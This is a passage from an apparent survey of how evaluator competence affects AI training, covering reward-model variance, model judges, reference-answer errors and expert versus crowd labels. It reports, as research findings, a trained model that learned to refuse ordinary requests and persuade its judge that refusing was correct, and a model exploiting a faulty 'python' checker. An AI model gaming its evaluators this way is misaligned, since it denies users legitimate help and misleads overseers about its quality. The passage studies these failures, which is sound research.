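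Reward-model accuracy can also mislead because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the size of the difference too. Suppose a language model gives the right and wrong answers to the insurance question equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly every time, but at first it pushes the language model towards the right answer only a fiftieth as hard as one that scores them 1 and 0. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the separation between scores by the variance of the rewards over the language model's own answers, and prove that when this variance is very low, training must be slow, however accurate the reward model is.

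In the main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using another reward model's scores as the gold reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. Training against it raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training against models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. After one pass through the training questions, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. It correlated at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

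The negative correlation is largely due to the artificially squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give different results. Their finding is about how fast a policy improves in short training runs. When training continues for long enough, the gains from a less accurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse. In best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. High reward variance also doesn't make up for low accuracy. In another experiment, which used public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

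### Changing the judge

A more direct way to measure the value of competence is to train the same system with evaluators of different ability and score the results independently. Computer programs are convenient for this because a researcher can score them by running them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve short programming problems. In the normal version, the reward came from running each program against a set of tests. In two other versions, a model judge read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. All the scores in the table come from running tests on 90 problems held out from training.

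| Source of the training reward | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The larger judge was almost as useful as running the tests. The smaller one also improved the score, but the score peaked early and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of passing results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. Gao and colleagues described the same pattern, except that here the tests define quality and the judge can be mistaken about it.

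Random errors did much less damage. Plesner and colleagues grouped the programs that the model wrote for each problem and reversed every test result in a randomly chosen 20% of the groups. The late scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and at 30% they fell by about two. The margin of error allows for larger losses, and reversing results for individual programs at random did more harm than reversing whole groups. Each result with a model judge comes from a single run, and part of every improvement may come from learning to present code in the required format. Even so, the gap between the two judges is large and in the direction one would expect if competence matters.

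In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the judge used in post-training on general requests, where answers can't be checked by running tests. A large model supplied the gold scores, and they trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. Some judges scored immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. With judges that scored immediately, the gold score always declined eventually, though larger judges generally led to a higher peak and a later decline.

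Agreement with the gold scores did not predict which judge would train the better model. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, but the models trained on its scores ended with low gold scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an alpha of 0.86, and the gold scores of a model trained on its scores kept rising. Another reasoning judge of the same size, which had not learned from the gold model's written reasoning, had an alpha of 0.85. When Liu and colleagues trained models against that judge, the models' gold scores declined.

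When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring model's answers, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade the judge that refusing was correct. This worked on the gold model and on a different judge on a public benchmark, where the trained model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against a standard opponent. The model had learned to exploit a systematic error in the gold evaluator itself, which people noticed only by reading the answers.

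Other experiments had mixed results. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three judges during training and found that they produced models of comparable quality. The judges named in its analysis are capable models, so the comparison provides little evidence about incompetent ones. In early experiments for *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model outscored the project's usual judge on a public test of accuracy, but models trained on the reward model's labels became significantly worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that a model trained on labels from a language model with only 125 million parameters scored 65.9% on a measure based on gold reward, compared with 64.4% for one trained on human labels.

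Large differences in accuracy seem to matter more reliably than small ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are not general thresholds, since the smaller judge in the programming experiment was far from perfect and still helped. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors, especially whether the system in training can learn to trigger them, matters more than how common they are.

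In an extreme example from an experiment with arithmetic problems, a model trained with a checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. A similar fault that caused wrong approvals only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi explain that the damage depended on how much a fault raised an answer's chance of approval, multiplied by how often the starting model triggered it. A test on a fixed set of answers can easily miss such a fault, because the answers that trigger it may be rare until training makes them common.

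An evaluator's error rate can also change because the answers get better. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a model judge without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger model. The comparison used separate models rather than one model at different stages of training, but it suggests that an evaluator may be competent to judge a system at the start of training but not at the end.

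## Whether an evaluator can judge answers it could not give

An evaluator that has fallen behind the system it judges may still be useful if judging an answer takes less skill than producing one. People who can't cook can usually tell when soup is too salty. AI researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where recognizing a name differs from recalling it unprompted, and to computer science, where the P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

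On some kinds of question, people may be little better at judging answers than at producing them. In the accounting example, the evaluator was shown the correct insurance expense and only had to recognize it, but she chose the other answer. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the same evaluators will still be able to judge a model's answers as it improves.

### A Sudoku, a proof, a diagnosis and an essay

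A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are still in place. This takes no skill at Sudoku or knowledge of how the solver found the solution. But if the solver says the puzzle has no solution, there is no grid to check, and the checker has to rule out every way of filling in the puzzle. How much easier it is to check an answer than to find it therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the problem.

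Proofs can be much harder to check. For example, someone might try to prove that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying the first few primes together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so they conclude that it must be a new prime and that longer lists will keep producing more. There are infinitely many primes, and the first five results (3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311) are all prime, but the sixth is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The correct inference is that the result is either prime or divisible by a prime missing from the list.

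Once somebody points to 30,031, a reader can confirm the error with a minute of arithmetic. Finding the error is harder, because nothing in the argument directs the reader to the sixth case. The reader has to ask whether a number with no factors on the list must be prime, as the writer should have done.

The evidence against a diagnosis may not appear in the diagnosis itself. Suppose a doctor says that a patient who is tired and gaining weight has an underactive thyroid. The diagnosis fits the symptoms, but so do depression and several other conditions. An evaluator who has heard only of thyroid disease will find nothing wrong. To judge whether the diagnosis is the most likely one, the evaluator has to think of the alternatives and weigh them, which amounts to diagnosing the patient again. A blood test makes the diagnosis much easier to judge, because the evaluator can compare hormone levels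 with a normal range.

An essay combines all of these difficulties. Many readers can tell whether it is clear and well organized, but only a reader who knows the subject will notice that it misstates a law or leaves out the strongest objection. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam for members of the Polish chamber that hears disputes over public contracts. All three failed the written part, a two-hour case analysis, and model judges' assessments often differed from those of the official examiners. Model judges in such tests usually compare an essay with a reference answer, which may not settle whether a different argument is also sound.

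### What makes checking cheap

Computer-checked proofs are among the easiest answers to verify. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, attribute this to every step having a single precise meaning and to the proof being made of self-contained parts that state their assumptions and conclusions. A checker can therefore examine one part at a time without remembering the whole argument.

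Barkallah and colleagues tried to give ordinary proofs the same properties. A language model rewrites a proof as a series of small modules, checks each module separately, and combines the reports into a verdict. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, this method found more of the errors than an ordinary model judge at every level of precision. On shorter competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. We would expect this pattern if the method helps mainly by avoiding long chains of reasoning. However, a faulty rewrite can change the argument before the model checks it.

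How hard an answer is to judge also depends on what the evaluator is asked about it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three model judges to rate explanations of why an AI system had denied a request. When the judges rated whether the stated reasons were true, they gave at least 84% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings barely tracked whether the explanations were faithful. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. On this question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated a working explanation above a failing one 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the three, did so only 67% of the time. The second question gives a judge a definite outcome to predict, but the judge still has to be capable of predicting it.

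Omissions are especially hard to notice because an evaluator has to reconstruct the derivation to spot a missing step, whereas an invented claim is visible on the page. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges read worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step, and decided whether the answer followed. The judge that objected most often did so for 22% of these solutions, and the largest judge for under 5%. A judge can reasonably pass such a solution if the reader can infer the missing step, so a pass is not necessarily an error.

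*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the reasoning that model judges wrote before giving a verdict. When judges did their own checking, they rederived a rule from examples, traced a program's steps, built a counterexample, or solved the problem independently and compared the results. Checking by solving the problem requires a judge to be able to produce a solution itself, while finding a single counterexample can take far less work. Judges that took shortcuts often repeated a claim from the answer as if that confirmed it. Reviewers described between 30% and 75% of the weakest judge's correct rejections as lucky, because the judge had not done the work that would justify them.

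Careful checking can take even experts a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours from mathematically trained annotators to label the steps in 200 model-written solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution including reviews. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a contest, the third batch of First Proof, in which incorrect proofs could receive negative scores while blank submissions received zero, because somebody has to read an incorrect proof.

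### Judges with and without the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether model judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, which resembles the insurance example, a business starts a two-year telephone lease on 1 April, with payments of 3,000, 9,000 and 9,000 dollars. The question asks how the lease affects the business's accounts for the year to 31 December. The payments total 21,000 dollars, so nine months of the lease cost 7,875, although the business has paid only 3,000.

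Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a public test for chatbots. Six language models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and three experts graded each response for correctness. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge chose between a response the experts had marked correct and one they had marked incorrect. The judge had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer as the reference.

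The study measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.86 means the judge and the experts agree 93% of the time, and a kappa of 0.16 means they agree 58% of the time. The table separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had missed.

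| Judge | Answered: no reference | Answered: own | Answered: expert's | Missed: no reference | Missed: own | Missed: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

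Without help, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. The gap widened when GPT-4o was given its own answers to compare the responses with. Correct answers were useful references, but wrong ones probably led it to favor responses that made the same mistake. Kappa on the missed questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16, a drop close to the study's margin of error, but the gap between the answered and missed questions is far larger than that margin.

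Expert references raised GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had missed to 0.83, close to its results on the rest. Although the missed questions were presumably harder, GPT-4o could compare a response with a correct answer well enough, and it had graded them poorly because it lacked that answer. With an expert's reference, the small Qwen model graded the questions it had missed better than GPT-4o graded its own missed questions without one.

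The experts graded with the same reference answers that the judge used, which may exaggerate the benefit. If a reference contained a mistake, the experts and the judge could both repeat it and be counted as agreeing. The study also left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, so it provides little evidence about answers that divide professionals.

A reference helps mainly because it is correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given expert references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed. The kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to make it wrong. A developer can therefore save effort by having experts check model-written references instead of writing new ones, but skipping the check can make the judge perform worse than it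 would with no reference.

### Errors in reference answers

Krumdick and colleagues found flaws in 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with their MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 had written these references, and people had been using them to judge other models. Some of the flawed answers reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Experts make mistakes in reference answers too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and a physicist in a neighboring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to get several wrong, but when the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. It solved 49 of the 50 problems. The physicists rechecked these solutions because Astra's answers differed,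 so they could have missed any mistake that Astra also made.

As a model improves, its disagreements with the reference answers become more likely to come from errors in the references. Suppose 5% of reference answers are wrong, and that the model's errors are independent of these and never match them. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, it disagrees with the reference on 24%, and it is right in about 17% of those disagreements. With the same references, a model that is wrong on only 2% of questions disagrees on 6.9%, and about 71% of its answers that are marked wrong are correct.

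Real physics tests show this pattern. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by a strong model on six public tests. In 194 cases, the question or the reference answer was defective. In another 95, the model was right and the grading was wrong. Only 19 were real mistakes. For four of the tests, the physicists looked only at questions on which the model had failed every attempt, so these figures do not give the share of all references that are wrong. They do show that a low score can be poor evidence of a model's ability when nobody has checked the references.

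Some of the grading errors were simple. For the tension in a rope, the model gave P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. When a question has several different good answers, the list of acceptable answers may be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models leave out valid alternatives when they write the standard for what to accept, so a response can fail because it differs from the answers the model listed. A developer who trains on these mistaken verdicts penalizes correct answers.

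### Judging a model stronger than the judge

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study what happens when a developer uses a weaker model to judge a stronger one. In the worst case, the judge ranks the models in exactly the wrong order.

Suppose there are ten yes/no questions and the judge's answers are the answer key. The judge is right on questions 1 to 7, model A on 1 to 8, and model B on 1 to 9. Both models match the key on the first seven. On question 8 both models are right and the judge is wrong, so both lose a point. On question 9 model A repeats the judge's mistake and gains a point, while model B is right and loses one. All three are wrong on question 10, so both models gain a point.

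| | Correct answers | Matches with the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 7 | 10 |
| Model A | 8 | 9 |
| Model B | 9 | 8 |

When a model gets a question right and the judge gets it wrong, the model's score falls. Training either model to match the judge on every question would reduce it to seven correct answers, although models trained on weak labels don't always copy every mistake in them.

The reversal requires that the better models be right wherever the judge is right, and that each question have only two possible answers, so that any two wrong answers match. Dorner and colleagues tried a more realistic case on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where two wrong answers often differ. The judge, Llama 3 70B, answered 79% of the questions correctly itself. Its judgments badly scrambled the ranking of the ten leading models but did not reverse it.

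High agreement with experts doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on a share r of a model's answers. If all the disagreements are wrong answers that the judge passed, the model's score is too high by 1 − r. If they are all correct answers that the judge failed, the score is too low by the same amount. The judge can err in one direction for one model and in the other for its rival, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than

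2(1 − r)

With 90% agreement, this margin is 20 percentage points. A model with a true score of 70% could appear to score 80%, while one with a true score of 85% appeared to score 75%. To separate two models two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a judge whose errors affect both models similarly can do much better.

Like the correction by Shen and colleagues, the one that Dorner and colleagues study uses trusted labels on a small sample to adjust a judge's overall result, not its individual verdicts. It simply subtracts the judge's average bias. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade 200 of them and pass 74%, where the judge had passed 81%. The judge was seven points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 73%. The correction removes the bias, but the small expert sample still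 adds random error. Dorner and colleagues prove that the best possible method makes each expert label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This holds however many answers the judge grades. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

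Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts match the experts' on 90 of the 100 answers, so the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. Even if it catches all ten wrong answers, it must also reject ten correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right. ρ² is then 0.44, and 560 expert labels used with the judge would be as useful as 1,000 without it. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, ρ² falls to 0.20 and the developer needs about 800 expert labels.

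The theorem allows much larger savings when checking is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each expert label can be worth up to four labels instead of two, and with a tenth as many mistakes, up to 20. In the experiments, which used MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limits apply to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model.

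### Results from newer judges

The judges in *No Free Labels* and the work by Dorner and colleagues are old. A model from late 2026 could probably answer most of the finance questions, and so grade answers to them well without a reference. The pattern would still hold if newer judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that evaluators have trouble judging answers to problems they could not solve themselves. It used Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 models as judges to detect solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was supposed to test. The judges missed these shortcuts on problems they could not solve, and their mistakes were mostly misses rather than false alarms.

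Mathematical proofs give more detailed evidence. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models both on writing university-level proofs and on judging 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. The table shows four of the eleven models, and its first column gives the share of undergraduate problems each model solved.

| Model | Problems solved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
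|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

GPT-5.5 still rejected only 73% of the invalid proofs, and only 55% when Kong and colleagues also required a sound reason for each rejection. These proofs were unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues had favored ones that another model judged inconsistently over repeated attempts.

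On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, models that solved more problems tended to reject more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to accept fewer valid ones, with a correlation of −0.49. As a result, solving ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with the overall judging score. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eleven models. Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception to the first trend, as it was among the best at writing proofs but rejected few invalid ones. Being able to solve a problem seems to help a judge find errors, but it doesn't ensure that the judge looks for them or sets a sensible standard.

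GPT-5.5 was often too strict. In 94 of 95 rejections of valid proofs, it objected to points that the experts considered minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Stricter judging can therefore catch more errors without making the verdicts more accurate overall. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports a similar result for research-level proofs. A structured checking procedure reduced GPT-6 Luna's false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false rejections rose and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. For proofs in computer code, however, the procedure raised agreement from 54% to 63%.

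The connection between solving and judging also appears outside advanced mathematics. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models and found that better problem solvers tended to check solutions more accurately. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the connection was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, judging performance leveled off at around 0.7 despite moderate improvements in solving ability.

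Models can produce good answers that they fail to recognize. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models looked at 32 attempts at each of a set of computer tasks and chose the one they judged best. On one set of tasks, small models achieved only 28% to 31% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while the larger GLM-5.2 achieved 53%. The small models could often complete a task if they tried enough times, but they were much worse at telling which attempt had worked. Factual questions can also be hard to check, because when an answer is only a name or a date, someone who doesn't know the fact has no reasoning to examine. *The Future of Facts* cites an experiment with an earlier model, Qwen-2, that found no generation-verification gap on a set of factual questions.

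Other results show that a judge can sometimes assess work it could not produce. Pandit and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 attempt recent olympiad problems, and only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. They also had it judge complete solutions by several models. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, was 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 90% and GPT-4.1 reached 59%. Some of the wrong solutions were probably easy to reject, but Claude Sonnet 4 still judged proofs much better than it wrote them.

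Training can widen this gap. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which had solved only 27% of the undergraduate problems, and trained it to judge proofs on about 2,000 examples that experts had annotated in detail. The model judged each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favorable. On 94 new proofs, it accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones, compared with 63% and 80% for GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement probably came from learning how strict the experts were. Even so, a model much worse than GPT-5.5 at writing proofs became better at judging them, because experts had taught it what to look for.

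## How experts and non-experts differ on the same AI outputs

If experts notice faults that other people miss, the two groups should give different preference labels to the same answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for such differences in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

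Each group had only two evaluators, so any disagreement within a group left it without a majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

These figures are weaker evidence of an expertise gap than they seem, because experts often disagree among themselves. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Even if all four evaluators were equally competent and each independently picked the better answer 80% of the time, with no ties, some disagreement between the groups would occur by chance. Both groups would be unanimous on 46% of comparisons, and they would choose opposite winners on 11% of those.

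Jha found a similar reversal rate in a dataset without crowdworkers. The creators of MT-Bench and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous. Even one person's preferences can vary. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers, once by choosing between them and once by scoring each answer separately. Two students made the same choice 59% of the time, and a student's scores matched that student's own choice only 60% of the time.

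Evidence that expertise matters would be more convincing if experts and non-experts still differed in the same direction after researchers pooled many judgments, or if experts' labels matched an independent criterion more often than non-experts' did.

### Stable rankings and reversed labels

When Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by win rate, the expert and crowd labels produced the same order. This can happen even if the two groups' labels are very different. Suppose models X and Y answer 100 accounting questions. On 50 of them, X gives a polished wrong answer and Y a terse correct one, and on the other 50 they do the reverse. Accountants always choose the correct answer and crowdworkers always choose the polished one. Each model wins 50 comparisons with either group, although the groups disagree on all 100.

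A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to reward polish. Jha suspects that the differences in MultiPref would affect reward models but did not train any, so it's unclear how many of those differences a reward model would learn.

The ranking's stability was also partly due to luck. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of changing places. The estimated chance that at least one model moves is 28% in a ranking of six, 86% in a ranking of ten and over 99.9% in a ranking of twenty, if the models are spread over the same range of win rates. The estimates for larger rankings assume that each model's win rate shifts independently, which is hard to check with six models.

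MultiPref has no answer key, so its labels can't show which group was right. The experts may have caught factual errors, or they may have cared about details that the person asking the question did not need.

### Translators and crowdworkers

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem before chatbots were common. Their main annual contest, WMT, used crowdworkers for many of its human evaluations. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from the 2020 contest on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows some of the average scores for English to German.

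| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

When professionals and crowdworkers scored the same translations, the professionals' scores covered a range four times as wide. The groups also ranked the translations differently. The crowdworkers scored the best machine translation above a paraphrased translation that linguists had produced by rewording an existing one as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favor literal translations because they are easier to check against the original. From Chinese to English, the professionals put both human translations at the top, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh out of ten.

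A separate group of professionals marked each error in the translations and rated its severity. Their error totals gave almost the same ranking as the first professionals' scores. This match is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between overall impressions, because an evaluator who marks an error has to point to it in the text. But both groups were translators and may have shared some tastes.

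The professionals also differed in severity. On Chinese-to-English translations, the harshest gave about 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient. This did little harm to the ranking because each professional marked all ten translations of the same documents.

The contest has since changed its practice. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 60 systems in which professional annotators marked the errors.

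The format of the task can make non-experts look more or less competent. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared the judgments of four professional translators and four students. When scoring passages from 0 to 6, the professionals preferred the published human translation 94.4% of the time and the students only 42%. When the students picked the best and worst of four or five versions, they preferred the human one 81.1% of the time. They may have found it easier to compare versions than to score them, although they also had fewer versions to consider. The study assumes that the published translation is better, and eight evaluators are too few to estimate the general size of the gap.

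Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can influence their preferences too. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared professional and AI translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. They couldn't reliably tell which was which, and often preferred the one they thought was human. They significantly favored the actual human translations only when they read closely.

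### Readers of fiction

The clearest evidence that non-experts can have different preferences, and not just noisier ones, comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short passages that imitated well-known authors. An MFA-trained writer wrote one passage in each pair and an AI model wrote the other, and none of the evaluators knew which was which.

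When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. Two general readers agreed with each other barely more often than chance (kappa 0.08), while the MFA-trained readers agreed more often (kappa 0.41). The general readers' combined preference for the AI passages was still statistically clear. Guessing doesn't explain it, because random errors alone could not have pushed their choices past 50% when the experts preferred the human passages.

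The result changed when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The MFA-trained readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Clichés and other stylistic habits had put off the trained readers before, and the fine-tuned model produced fewer of them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related comparison based on majority votes, found that fine-tuning reduced the gap between the groups on writing quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The difference between two groups of evaluators therefore depends partly on which model they are judging.

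The MFA-trained readers may have recognized faults that most readers would learn to see with practice, or they may have shared the tastes of American writing programs. A developer building a tool for general readers could reasonably prefer the general readers' labels.

### Health advice

In health care there is more agreement that some answers are wrong. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare answers from two OpenAI models to 25 questions in their own field and explain their choices. One dietitian said an answer should have warned someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Someone without their training could easily miss either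 problem.

The experts did not always want more information. A psychologist praised one short answer partly because a longer one might cause needless worry in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. An evaluator who takes length as a sign of expertise would prefer the longer one.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate 90 answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to questions posted online. The physicians rated the three models clearly differently, scoring ChatGPT highest for accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

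However, the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. Some of the difference in their ratings may therefore come from the criteria rather than from what each group could detect.

### How far experts agree with one another

Physicians disagree with each other about AI answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether AI answers met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of answers overall, and two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The real physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

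Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases and could include differences of opinion and careless mistakes, which are hard to separate because most cases had only two physicians. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

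Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. A developer might therefore gain more from giving physicians clearer questions than from replacing the strictest physicians, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The physicians agreed most about clearly good or bad answers and least about borderline ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a case that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement. But in other studies, experts also tend to disagree about the same items as non-experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between subject experts classifying texts was 93% on easy texts and 60% on hard ones, and agreement among non-experts fell by a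 similar amount.

Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians rated treatment recommendations from AI systems and physicians for one diabetes case. The study measured their agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the recommendations. The correlation ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight criteria and was highest for whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate.

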